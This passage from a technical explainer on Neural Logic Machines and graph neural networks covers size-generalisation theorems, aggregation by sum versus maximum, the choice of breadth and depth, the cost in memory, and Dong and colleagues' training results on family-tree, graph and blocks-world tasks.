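So Marcus's conclusion holds for one way of representing items, and neural networks can represent them in other ways. Rocha and colleagues take the successes as support for their own criterion, that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. In that form the criterion is hard to test, because a system that does well on a shifted test set may still fail on inputs that the set doesn't include. Their rule for combined systems is more useful. Under this rule, a computed quantity has the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and no others.

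This rule gives only partial grounds for expecting an NLM to transfer. An NLM reaches its conclusions without using a fitted description of any individual object, so Marcus's argument doesn't apply. But it computes every conclusion with fitted units, and Rocha and colleagues warn that small errors in fitted components can grow from stage to stage, because each later stage can multiply them. In an NLM, weights of about 10 prevent this by holding copied facts at 0.99, provided that the units encode the right rule. It remains unclear whether training on small scenes can ensure that they do.

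### A guarantee for all larger graphs

Luo and colleagues prove that it can, at least in principle. Their theorem covers networks of fixed precision, in which every intermediate result takes a set number of bits. Suppose that the architecture can represent the correct function f. Then there is a size N such that, for every network M of that architecture,

$$M(G)=f(G)\ \text{for all } |G|\le N\quad\Longrightarrow\quad M(G)=f(G)\ \text{for all } G.$$

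Each case is a set of objects with their relations. Any network that gets every case with up to N objects right also gets every larger case right, no matter how it was trained.

The proof works by counting. If an intermediate result has b bits, there are at most (2ᵇ) to the power 2ᵇ ways to map one such result to another. For eight truth values of one bit each, that is about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. This number is finite and doesn't grow with the number of objects. Each network that differs from f gives a wrong answer on some graph, so for each one we can take the size of the smallest such graph. There are finitely many different networks, so one of these sizes is the largest, and N can be that size. Luo and colleagues leave this last step implicit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, supply it in a more general form: one fixed amount of training is enough for every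 possible target exactly when the number of candidate functions is finite.

The theorem does not give the value of N, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite set of objects makes it true. A large enough NLM can represent any such sentence, so if N could be calculated from the network's dimensions, checking every case with up to N objects would decide what Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers, with the length of the text in place of the number of objects. There is no computable bound in general, even with two layers. With fixed precision there is one, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program to be learned. *Non-Asymptotic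 Length Generalization* (2025) points out that a network may be certain to generalise eventually and still appear never to do so, because the training inputs would have to be impractically long.

The training data is a problem too, because the theorem requires every possible input up to size N. With a single directed relation and no links from an object to itself, n objects have n(n − 1) possible links, each present or absent:

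| Objects | Possible graphs | Different graphs if names don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 218 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 9,608 |
| 6 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,540,944 |
| 7 | about 4.4 trillion | 882,033,440 |

Because an NLM ignores names, it needs only one graph from each group of renamed copies, and the last column counts these groups. This reduces the number of graphs by a factor of almost 700 at six objects, but adding a few more objects soon increases it by more than that. A second relation squares the numbers in the middle column. Luo and colleagues trained on 800 sampled graphs per task in their own experiments. There are about 35 trillion possible undirected graphs with ten nodes, so the theorem alone can't explain why those networks succeeded on larger graphs.

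For finding shortest paths, researchers know a small training set that is sufficient for transfer to graphs of any size. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a GNN in which each node takes the minimum over its neighbours. This matches the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly sets a node's distance to the smallest value of "neighbour's distance plus length of the link". A minimal network that carries out one step of the algorithm can be trained on just eight graphs, each with one or two links. If every output on those eight is within ε/20 of the right answer, then the error on any graph is at most a fraction ε of the answer, plus ε. For several steps, the researchers add a penalty for every nonzero weight and show that a network close to the best possible score must be carrying out the algorithm. The guarantee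 holds only for the number of steps used in training. The researchers also designed the training graphs around the algorithm, which someone looking for an unknown rule cannot do.

### Why summing over objects breaks the guarantee

Many GNNs add up the messages from neighbours instead of taking a maximum. A sum can grow with the number of objects, so no fixed number of bits can hold it, and the counting argument fails. With exact sums, a unit can represent "x has at least k neighbours" for any k, so there are infinitely many possible rules. In training graphs of up to ten nodes, no node has more than nine neighbours, so "at least ten" and "at least a thousand" are both always false, and they can't be distinguished by training on more graphs of that size. Raising the maximum training size N leaves the same problem for larger k.

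Sums can also cause errors when the rule is right. In the worked example, a false entry had the value 0.007 instead of 0. The maximum of any number of such entries is still 0.007, but their sum reaches 0.5 at about 75 entries. A unit with a threshold of 0.5 then wrongly indicates that something is on top of x.

*Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (2024) proves that for each floating-point format there is a k such that copies of the same value beyond the kth don't change a sum. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) extends this to averages. So on a real computer the theorem covers sums as well. But in the common 32-bit format, adding ones only stops having an effect at 16,777,216, and training on all graphs of that size is impractical.

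Luo and colleagues trained NLMs of breadth 3 to find grandparents in families of 20 people. The version using maximum and the version using sum both reached 100%. On families of 80, the maximum version stayed at 100%, while the sum version fell to 35.7%.

### When the shared rule is wrong

Sharing weights ensures that the network applies one rule everywhere, but that rule can be the wrong one. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues show this in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) with the task of counting the links in a graph. A network with two weights, a and w, can do this by summing a + w × (number of neighbours) over all nodes. Adding up the neighbours counts every link twice, so the right weights are a = 0 and w = ½. But if all the training graphs are rings, which have as many links as nodes, any weights with a + 2w = 1 fit perfectly, including a =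 1 and w = 0, which count the nodes instead of the links.

Gradient descent stops at the first solution it reaches that fits the training graphs. If it starts from a = 0.5 and w = 0, it ends at a = 0.6 and w = 0.2, and the network answers 110 on a graph with 50 nodes and 200 links. If both weights start at zero, it ends at a = 0.2 and w = 0.4, and the answer for the same graph is 170. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when the training graphs are too uniform, a one-layer network with random starting weights will, with probability 1, end at a solution that doesn't generalise. The usual penalties on large weights do not, in general, select the right solution either.

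They also prove a broader result about local patterns, meaning the information about its surroundings that can reach a node in a given number of rounds. If every test graph contains a pattern that was absent from training, then some network fits the training graphs perfectly but has arbitrarily large error on every test graph. Larger graphs often contain new patterns, since their nodes tend to have more neighbours. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), a GNN called GIN learned to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes but failed on larger ones, although it used the same weights at every node. Two other networks with more global components kept their accuracy.

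These results concern networks that add up messages, and an NLM is less prone to this failure. Taking a maximum or minimum discards the number of neighbours, and a unit without a hidden layer cannot assign an arbitrary answer to each combination of inputs. An NLM can still learn a rule that only happens to fit the training data. If no training scene contains both an ambulance and a police car, "stop for an ambulance" and "stop for an ambulance unless there is a police car" agree on every training scene, however many agents the scenes contain. If the network has learned the version with the exception, it will apply it consistently to every ambulance in new scenes. Yang, Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of candidate rules above two and a training set of any size, some way of dividing the cases into training and test makes learning fail for some target.

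## Choosing depth and arity: which rules the network can represent

The designer of an NLM has to choose its breadth and depth before training. If either is too small, no setting of the weights can represent the right rule, and more data won't help. If the breadth is too large, the tables may not fit in memory. A designer who can guess roughly what the rule looks like can write it down and work out both numbers from it.

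### Reading the two numbers off a rule

The breadth has to equal the largest number of objects that any step considers together. Take transitivity:

```
Linked(x, z) ← Linked(x, y) and Linked(y, z)
```

Like TwoAbove earlier, this rule has a hidden middle variable, so applying it once takes breadth 3 and two layers.

"Has exactly two outgoing edges" needs more. Dong and colleagues write it with four distinct nodes:

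```
TwoOut(x) ← there exist y and z such that, for all w:
            HasEdge(x, y) and HasEdge(x, z) and not HasEdge(x, w)
```

Here w stands for any node other than x, y and z, so the network can't deal with w separately. It has to build a table over four objects and then remove three of them, one per layer:

| Layer | What it computes | Arity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x has edges to y and z | 3 |
| 2 | x has edges to y and z but not to w | 4 |
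| 3 | the same for all w (minimum) | 3 |
| 4 | the same for some z (maximum) | 2 |
| 5 | the same for some y (maximum) | 1 |

Dong and colleagues used this size, five layers and breadth 4, for this task. They used a breadth of 3 or less for all their other tasks.

A rule can need less breadth than its number of variables suggests. In the blocks world, a block x should move if some block y below it is out of place, and y is out of place if no object z in the target scene matches it. The rule has three variables, but the network can work out which blocks are out of place before it considers x, so it never has to handle all three at once. Breadth 2 is enough, and the nine handwritten rules for "should move" fit into four layers. Dong and colleagues used seven layers for their blocks-world network, which also had to choose where to put the block.

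### What each breadth can express

Luo and colleagues relate breadth to first-order logic with counting, which adds statements of the form "at least n objects y satisfy this condition". They give two bounds:

- For every formula with at most B variables, counting included, some NLM of breadth B and sufficient depth computes it.
- For every B, some formula with B variables is beyond any NLM of breadth B − 1, however deep.

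The first bound assumes that the network reduces tables by summing, because a sum can count, unlike the maximum and minimum used in the original NLM. The second bound also holds for maximum and minimum, because its proof covers any way of combining the entries that ignores their order.

Using sums can reduce the breadth a task needs. With sums, "exactly two outgoing edges" takes only two variables. Layer 1 sums HasEdge(x, y) over y and computes whether x has at least two outgoing edges and whether it has at least three. Layer 2 checks that the first is true and the second is false. For 50 nodes, the largest table then has 2,450 entries instead of 5.5 million.

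Luo and colleagues' experiments show the same effect. One task was to detect whether any node in a graph has two neighbours. On ten-node graphs, a breadth-2 NLM scored 65.3% with the maximum and 100% with sums. On 30-node graphs, the version with sums fell to 88.3%, while a breadth-3 NLM with the maximum scored 100% at both sizes. Sums have no fixed range, so the earlier guarantee for larger graphs does not apply to networks that use them. The strongest result on what an NLM can express is therefore about different networks from the strongest result on how it generalises.

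As a compromise between taking the maximum and taking the full sum, a graph network can add up only the k largest values. For the values 3, 2 and 2, the maximum is 3, the sum of the two largest is 5 and the full sum is 7. Such a network can count up to k, and its range doesn't grow with the graph. For "exactly two edges", k = 3 is enough. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025) study these networks in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*. They prove that if each node aggregates separately over its neighbours and its non-neighbours, these networks express exactly the two-variable formulas with counting, while networks that use the maximum express exactly the two-variable formulas without counting. A breadth-2 NLM also has access to both linked and unlinked pairs, so the same limits should apply to it.

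Averaging is a poor choice for a rule that has to transfer to larger problems, even though a rounded average has a fixed range. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) compares averaging with summing and taking the maximum, in networks that aggregate over neighbours only. If a single network has to work for every graph size, as transfer requires, averaging is the least expressive of the three, under mild assumptions about the rest of the network. If there can be a different network for each size, averaging is more expressive than the maximum and less expressive than summing.

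### Why each extra arity adds power

Luo and colleagues prove that for any B, once the networks are deep enough, breadth B + 1 can express more than breadth B. For example, a breadth-2 network can't distinguish a hexagon from two separate triangles, even if it uses sums. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours and three non-neighbours. The network starts with the same values at every node, and each node receives the same information in every layer, so all the nodes stay alike in both graphs. A breadth-3 network can distinguish the graphs because its table of triples has entries for three nodes that are all linked, which occur only in the triangles.

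For higher breadths, the proof uses pairs of graphs that Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed in 1992. It assumes that the network aggregates by summing, because telling those graphs apart may require counting. A simpler argument works for the maximum and minimum. At breadth 2, the network gives the same outputs for two identical blocks with no relations between them as for three such blocks, because all entries in a given table have the same value in both scenes. At breadth 3, it can tell the scenes apart, because the table of triples is empty for two blocks and has six entries for three. The same argument separates breadth B from breadth B + 1, using scenes of B and B + 1 blocks.

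### The equivalence with higher-order graph networks

A higher-order GNN keeps a list of numbers for each tuple of B nodes instead of for each node. With pairs, the tuple (x, z) receives a message for every other node y:

$$\mathrm{Received}(x,z)=\sum_{y} g\big(h(x,z),\,h(y,z),\,h(x,y)\big)$$

Here h is the list for a pair and g is a small shared network. Luo and colleagues prove that a higher-order GNN on B-tuples can express exactly what an NLM of breadth B + 1 can. An NLM reproduces one round of messages in two layers. The first expands the pair tables to triples and applies g, and the second reduces over y. The proof uses sums in both the GNN and the NLM, but these two steps work equally well if both use the maximum.

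An ordinary GNN therefore corresponds to an NLM of breadth 2, and a GNN on pairs to one of breadth 3. This matters for any claim that NLMs generalise better than graph networks, because comparing a breadth-3 NLM with an ordinary GNN is largely a comparison of arities. On their grandparent task, described earlier, Luo and colleagues got these results with the maximum after training on families of 20:

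| Network | 20 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| GNN on single nodes | 84.0% | 64.8% |
| NLM, breadth 2 | 82.3% | 65.6% |
| GNN on pairs | 100% | 100% |
| NLM, breadth 3 | 100% | 100% |

Networks with equal expressive power can still perform differently after training. In deciding whether any path joins two nodes, the breadth-3 NLM scored 100% on graphs of both 10 and 80 nodes, while the GNN on pairs scored 84.0% and 71.9%.

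### Trading depth for breadth

To decide whether a path of at most k edges joins node S to node T, a network of breadth 2 can mark S and then repeat one step k times, marking every neighbour of a marked node. Each repetition takes two layers, so the depth grows in proportion to k.

Luo and colleagues prove that breadth 2 allows nothing fundamentally faster. They take two separate chains of k nodes each, with S at one end of one chain and T at the far end of either the same chain or the other one. Information moves one step along a chain in each round, so until about k/2 rounds have passed, no node has received information from both S and T, and the two cases produce the same collection of values. The argument applies to sums as well as to the maximum.

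At breadth 3 the network can double the distance each time:

```
Within2(x, z) ← Edge(x, z)
Within2(x, z) ← Edge(x, y) and Edge(y, z)
Within4(x, z) ← Within2(x, z)
Within4(x, z) ← Within2(x, y) and Within2(y, z)
```

Each doubling needs only the maximum and takes two layers, so depth grows in proportion to log k. Dong and colleagues' network for paths of up to four edges has breadth 3 and four layers, exactly enough for two doublings.

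For k = 16, the method that marks nodes takes 32 layers and the doubling method takes eight. But the doubling method uses tables of triples. With 50 nodes, its eight tables need storage for 940,800 entries in total, twelve times the 78,400 in the other method's 32 tables of pairs.

Unlike extra breadth, extra depth doesn't always let a network express more. For networks of fixed precision and a given breadth B, Luo and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that if one depth grows faster than another by more than a factor of log n, where n is the number of objects, the deeper networks can express more. Researchers in distributed computing have proved a similar theorem about computers that exchange short messages, but it assumes that each computer can store an unlimited amount, which a fixed-precision network can't. With unlimited precision the conjecture is false, because depth beyond the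 order of n to the power B − 1 adds nothing.

### Which planning problems a fixed network can solve

For a policy, the designer usually can't write down the rule in advance. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, estimate the size of the network from the planning problem itself. They work backwards from a goal to the conditions that must hold before the last action. In their blocks world, a hand holds at most one block at a time, and clearing block b when a rests on it goes like this:

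```
To achieve Clear(b), when a is on b:
  1. achieve Clear(a)
  2. achieve HandFree, while keeping Clear(a) true
  3. lift a off b
```

The regression width is the largest number of conditions that the planner has to keep true while it achieves another. In this example it is 1, because the planner has to keep block a clear while it frees the hand. Putting the block just taken off block a back would free the hand, but block a would no longer be clear. The definition also requires an order of conditions in which the best plan for the earlier ones always extends to a best plan for the later ones.

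If the regression width is k and no predicate takes more than β objects, a network of breadth (k + 1)β is enough, with depth proportional to the length of the plan. That gives breadth 4 for the blocks world and 2 for Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages. The network can be much smaller if a simple formula can pick the right backward step in each state. The depth then depends on how many steps back the reasoning goes, and the breadth can be as low as β.

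Mao and colleagues apply this to six standard domains, with a single fact as the goal:

| Domain | Task | Regression width | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | carry balls between rooms | 0 | fixed | fixed |
| Blocks world | rearrange blocks | 1 | fixed | grows |
| Logistics | deliver packages | 0 | fixed | grows |
| Rover | collect samples on a planet | 0 | fixed | grows |
| Elevator | take passengers to their floors | 0 | fixed | grows |
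| Sokoban | push boxes into place | none | grows | grows |

A fixed depth is enough for Gripper because the robot can go directly from any room to any other, so it never has to find a path. In Logistics the chain of backward steps is as long as the route, in Elevator it depends on the number of floors, and in the blocks world it is as long as the stack on top of the target block. Sokoban has no fixed breadth because several boxes can block the way, and no simple rule determines the order in which to move them.

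These sizes are upper bounds, since they come from constructions that work and smaller networks might work too. For Logistics, growing depth is hard to avoid at breadth 2, because finding a route resembles the problem of connecting S and T. In the blocks world, however, if the input includes Above(x, y), one rule can find the top of b's stack, which is the clear block above b. Dong and colleagues' inputs contained this information, which helps explain how seven layers could handle 50 blocks.

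A goal made up of several facts is harder because there is usually no fixed order of achieving them that gives the shortest plan. If the plan doesn't have to be the shortest, a policy for Logistics, Gripper, Rover or Elevator can achieve the facts one at a time.

It is possible to check before training whether two variables are enough. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, list the states of small problems and convert each one to a graph. They then look for pairs of states that two-variable formulas with counting can't tell apart but that are at different distances from the goal. If there is such a pair, no network limited to those formulas can learn the right distances. They found conflicts in Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite, and three variables appeared to be enough in every domain they tested. (Mao and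 colleagues' breadth of 2 for Logistics is for goals of a single fact, and GNN policies limited to two variables do fail on fuller versions of the domain.)

The limit affects symbolic methods too. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) describes a learner whose features use two variables with counting. The learner found no general policy in 14 domains. It ran out of time in three, and in the other 11 the policy needed features that two variables can't express.

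### Memory and time

The number of entries in one predicate's table grows quickly with its arity:

| Objects | Arity 2 | Arity 3 | Arity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 | 5,527,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 | about 994 billion |

A layer needs several times this much. With eight predicates per group at breadth 3, the unit for triples receives 16 predicates in six argument orders, or 96 numbers per triple. At four bytes each, that is 45 megabytes for 50 objects and 383 gigabytes for 1,000. Training usually stores these values for every layer. Dong and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

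$$m^{B}\,D\,C^{2}$$

for m objects, breadth B, depth D and C predicates per group. Doubling the number of objects therefore takes about eight times as long at breadth 3. They suggest keeping the number of objects below about 1,000.

A higher-order GNN can save memory by not storing triples (x, y, z). For each pair (x, z), it can go through the nodes y one at a time and keep only a running maximum or sum. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) uses a known result that this kind of update on k-tuples has the same expressive power as a standard method on (k + 1)-tuples, but needs memory only of order nᵏ. With pairs of 1,000 objects, that means a million entries per predicate instead of a billion. The running time is still cubic, and during training the program has to recompute the messages instead of storing them.

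Computation grows the same way in other logical networks. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (Jung, Marra and Kuželka, 2026) uses a model that scores every group of k objects, which takes on the order of nᵏ operations. The original model can't express "no node is isolated" at any fixed k, because it has no "for all" or "there exists". An NLM can express it at breadth 2. Jung and colleagues replaced the group scores with a graph network that passes messages across the whole structure.

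### Storing only the relations that hold

Most relations hold for few pairs of objects. In a family of 200 people there are 39,800 ordered pairs, and very few of them are grandparent and grandchild. Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues (2023) use this sparsity in *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* to reduce the computing resources an NLM needs. Their system, SpaLoc, stores only the tuples with nonzero values and treats all others as zero.

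The designer doesn't know in advance which intermediate tuples will matter, so the network has to learn this. SpaLoc gives each tuple a gate value g between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty based on

$$H(g)=\frac{\left(\sum_i |g_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

H is 10 if ten gates out of a hundred are 1 and the rest are 0, and 100 if all hundred are equal. Training therefore pushes most gates towards zero, and at test time the program drops tuples whose gate is below 0.05.

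When training graphs are large, SpaLoc also trains on small samples of them. It starts each sample from a few nodes and adds their neighbours, so that related people tend to stay together. A sample can still omit someone who links two relatives, so SpaLoc multiplies each label by the share of connecting paths that the sample preserves. With samples of 20 people from families of 2,000, a network trained on samples built from neighbours scored 100% on grandparents, while one trained on randomly chosen people scored 0%.

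On the "uncle" task with 200 people, Xiao and colleagues found that SpaLoc used 214 megabytes of memory and the ordinary NLM used 3,846. On two other family tasks, SpaLoc's memory use grew roughly with the square of the number of people instead of the cube. SpaLoc also trained on families of 2,000 people, where the NLM ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and it handled knowledge graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

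The savings depend on the rule. Xiao and colleagues warn that SpaLoc may do badly when the answer depends on distant nodes, as in recognising a fifth cousin. Negation can also fill the tables with true entries. NotUnder, in the earlier example, is true for most pairs of blocks, so a sparse network should first compute "something is on x" and then negate the result. Very large sets of objects remain a problem even when the rules are simple. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) reports reasoning with tensors over a knowledge graph of 14,000 entities, but graphs with millions of entities would need sparse storage and approximation.

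### How a wrong choice shows itself

The symptoms depend on which setting is wrong. These results come from Luo and colleagues for the graph and family tasks and from Mao and colleagues for the planning tasks, all with NLMs:

| Task | Wrong setting | Training size | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a triangle | breadth 2 | 51.0% | 49.2% (30 nodes) |
| Find grandparents | breadth 2 | 82.3% | 65.6% (80 people) |
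| Pick three matching parts | 1 layer | 20% | 0% (50 objects) |
| Logistics | always 3 layers | 100% | 23% (50 cities) |
| Clear a block | always 3 layers | 100%, 2.9 moves | 100%, 15.7 moves (50 blocks) |
| Detect a path of three edges | sum, at breadth 3 | 100% | 65.4% (30 nodes) |

Too little breadth usually lowers the score even on problems of the training size, though a score of 82.3% could be mistaken for a sign that the network needs more data. Too little depth may not affect the score until the problems get larger. The three-layer Logistics network was deep enough for every training problem and failed only when the routes became longer. When Mao and colleagues increased the depth with the number of cities, to 11 layers for 50 cities, the success rate stayed at 100%.

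The block-clearing policy is easier to misjudge because its success rate never drops. Putting clear blocks on the table at random eventually uncovers the target, so even a network that can't find the top of the right stack succeeds. The problem shows up only in the number of moves. With 50 blocks, using eight layers cut the average from 15.7 moves to 3.5.

Testing on larger problems can separate these causes if the number of objects and the chain length vary independently. Errors that increase with chain length suggest too little depth. Errors that increase with the number of objects at a fixed chain length probably come from a sum over objects or a rule that only happened to fit the training data.

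A low score at the training size is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues increased depth and width until accuracy stopped improving, so the most likely explanation for a low score is too little breadth. But their breadth-4 NLM reached only 82% at detecting four nodes that are all linked to one another, even though some setting of its weights solves the task exactly. They don't know why it fell short. A designer who has a candidate rule can check whether the network can represent it by setting the weights by hand, as in the worked example with Moveable. If it can, the low score is due to the training.

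## Training on small problems and testing on larger ones

An NLM with enough breadth and depth can represent the right rule, but it still has to learn that rule in training. Dong and colleagues trained on problems with 20 objects or fewer and tested on problems with up to 100. They reported perfect scores on the larger problems in all thirteen tasks, although in some tasks most training runs failed.

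### Learning relations from labelled examples

In ten of the thirteen tasks, the network has to work out a property or relation. For the family trees, the input lists who is whose father, mother, son or daughter, and one task is to work out who is whose uncle. For the graphs, the input gives the edges and each node's colour, and one task is to find all pairs of nodes joined by a path of at most six edges.

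Every object or pair comes with the right answer, and the network minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where p with subscript i is the probability that the network gives to the right answer in case i. A right answer given with 99% confidence costs 0.01, and a wrong answer given with 99% confidence costs 4.6. Dong and colleagues used 50,000 to 200,000 randomly generated examples per task. They counted a run as graduated when its loss on the training data fell below a threshold, usually 10⁻⁶.

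### Learning actions from rewards

In the other three tasks the network sorts numbers by swapping two at a time, walks through a graph to a target node, or rearranges blocks. Nobody tells it the right move. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing within a move limit and loses 0.01 for every move. The training method, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each attempt by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\big[v_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)+\beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi(s_t;\theta))\big].$$

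Here π is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α is the step size. The quantity v is the total reward from move t onwards, with each successive reward multiplied by a further factor of 0.99. If v is positive, the move becomes more likely. For the first move, v is 0.78 in a 12-move solution and −0.33 in a failed attempt that runs to 40 moves. H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all moves are equally likely, so the β term makes the network less likely to settle on one kind of move too early.

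The main reward arrives only when every block is in place. Twelve blocks can be stacked in about 12.5 billion ways, so an untrained policy will almost never reach the target by chance, whereas two blocks have only three arrangements. Dong and colleagues therefore ordered the training by number of objects, which is called curriculum learning. The first blocks-world lesson has two blocks, the eleventh and last has twelve, and the network has to pass an exam in each lesson to move to the next.

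| Task | Objects in training | Move limit | Training attempts | Attempts per exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 4 to 10 | 2 per number | 1,000 | 200 |
| Path finding | 3 to 12 | length of the shortest path | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Blocks world | 2 to 12 | 4 per block | 50,000 | 3,000 |

Each exam draws problems from the three most recent lessons. The pass mark is 100% for the last lesson and half a percentage point lower for each lesson before it, so it is 95% for the first blocks-world lesson. A run graduates if it passes the final exam. This test is strict, because a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without a failure.

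Dong and colleagues also trained the model on problems from its exams. They kept solved and failed problems in separate pools, and in the blocks world they drew 40% of the training problems from the failed pool. Otherwise, once the policy solved 99% of problems, only one training problem in a hundred would be a hard one.

In the blocks world, the network also needed to learn to predict whether a move is valid or what it will do, while learning to act. The cross-entropy loss for this prediction had a weight of 0.1. The correct prediction is known after every move, so the network gets useful feedback even when it never reaches the target. Predicting validity also requires concepts like Moveable and Placeable, which the policy needs anyway.

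### Results at the larger sizes

Dong and colleagues compared the NLM with a memory network and differentiable ILP. The memory network stores each fact in a slot, labelled with numbers that identify the objects, and answers a question by looking up slots several times in a row. Differentiable ILP is a neural version of the rule search described earlier. It generates candidate rules from templates and learns a weight for each by gradient descent.

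In the relation tasks, all three models trained on families of 20 people or graphs of 10 nodes. The memory network's score in the table is the average of its accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on false cases, because otherwise always answering "no" would score well on rare relations.

| Task | Memory network, training size | Memory network, 100 people or 50 nodes | Differentiable ILP, 100 or 50 | NLM, 100 or 50 |
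|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 99.9% | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a sister | 85.5% | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Grandparent | 84.7% | 63.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncle | 85.8% | 64.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Maternal great-uncle | 98.4% | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Next to a red node | 94.6% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 90.5% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 58.8% | 67.9% | 100% | 100% |
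| Exactly one outgoing edge | 99.7% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 61.8% | 87.7% | out of memory | 100% |

The NLM clearly transfers better than the memory network, especially on the family trees. But differentiable ILP matches it on nine of the ten tasks, so these results give no reason to think that an NLM generalises better than a system that learns weights for explicit rules. The NLM's advantage over differentiable ILP is that it scales better. Differentiable ILP ran out of memory on "exactly two outgoing edges", which needs an intermediate predicate over three objects, and it could not handle the decision tasks at all.

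In the decision tasks, each entry gives the share of problems solved and the average number of moves in the solved ones:

| Task | Memory network, 10 objects | Memory network, 50 objects | NLM, 10 objects | NLM, 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100%, 22 moves | 90%, 986.6 moves | 100%, 8 moves | 100%, 45 moves |
| Path finding | 45%, 13.3 moves | 12%, 42.7 moves | 100%, 4 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
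| Blocks world | 0% | 0% | 100%, 12 moves | 100%, 84 moves |

The blocks-world comparison says little about transfer, because the memory network never learned the task at the training size.

Sorting is the easiest of the three. The input includes whether any two numbers are in the wrong order, and repeatedly swapping such pairs eventually sorts the list, so the 100% is less impressive than the number of moves. The minimum number of swaps needed to sort a random list of 50 numbers is about 45.5 on average, and the NLM's average, reported as a whole number, was 45. In the blocks world, the simple strategy of putting every block on the ground and then building the target takes at most two moves per block. For 50 blocks that is at most 100 moves, half the limit that applied in training, and the NLM took 84.

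### How much a perfect score proves

The scores come from 1,000 random problems per task, so a network that makes no mistakes could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Dong and colleagues also ran one blocks-world network on 100,000 problems without a failure, and concluded with 99.7% confidence that it solves at least 99.98% of them. An exact calculation raises this lower bound to 99.994%. Both figures apply only to problems drawn in the same random way.

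A wrong rule can pass such a test if the cases that expose it are rare. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, found two examples. They trained a different kind of rule-learning network on the same ten kinds of relation task, ten times each. A program then extracted a formula from each trained network and tried to prove that it matches the target rule on inputs of every size. Of the 100 trained networks, 79 made no errors on test problems with up to 500 objects, and the program proved 74 of those correct. Among the other five, one had learned "x has exactly one outgoing edge, and some node in the graph is not red", and another had learned the same rule with two edges instead of one. Both rules are wrong when every node is red, which never happened in the random test graphs.

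Larger random problems can also be easier than small ones. In Hara and Watanabe's graphs of 500 nodes, every pair of nodes was joined by a path of at most six edges, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 100%. Dong and colleagues scattered nodes over a square and linked each to its nearest neighbours, so their graphs may not have had this problem. But their memory network did better on two tasks when the graphs grew from 10 to 50 nodes, so size alone did not make at least those two tasks harder.

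### How many runs graduated

Dong and colleagues trained each NLM ten times from different random starting weights. All ten runs graduated in seven of the tasks, and these are the other six:

| Task | Score on larger problems | Runs that graduated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle | 100% | 9 of 10 | 55.5–99.7% |
| Next to a red node | 100% | 9 of 10 | 55.5–99.7% |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 100% | 6 of 10 | 26.2–87.8% |
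| Path finding | 100% | 6 of 10 | 26.2–87.8% |
| Blocks world | 100% | 4 of 10 | 12.2–73.8% |
| Maternal great-uncle | 100% | 2 of 10 | 2.5–55.6% |

The intervals use the method that Hara and Watanabe apply to the published counts. They are wide because there are only ten runs. For the maternal great-uncle task, the data are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 1 in 40 to more than 1 in 2.

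A score of 100% can only describe runs that passed the final exam. In the blocks world, for example, six of the ten policies never did. The results therefore support the claim that if an NLM masters the small problems completely, it also solves the larger ones, but they don't show that training an NLM will usually produce a general rule.

The selection is fair because graduation depends only on performance at the training sizes, not on how well a network does with 50 blocks. Anyone using the method can select networks the same way, but it takes extra training. If the observed rates are right, each success takes about two and a half runs in the blocks world and five for the maternal great-uncle. Dong and colleagues don't report how the failed runs do on larger problems. A network that solves 98% of the small problems might solve nearly as many of the large ones, or almost none.

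Dong and colleagues attribute the low graduation rate for the maternal great-uncle task to a shortage of examples, because few people in a family of 20 have one. When they allowed training families of up to 30 people, the rate rose from 20% to 50%. A risk of training on small problems is that the relation of interest may hardly ever occur in them.

### What the blocks-world network has to find

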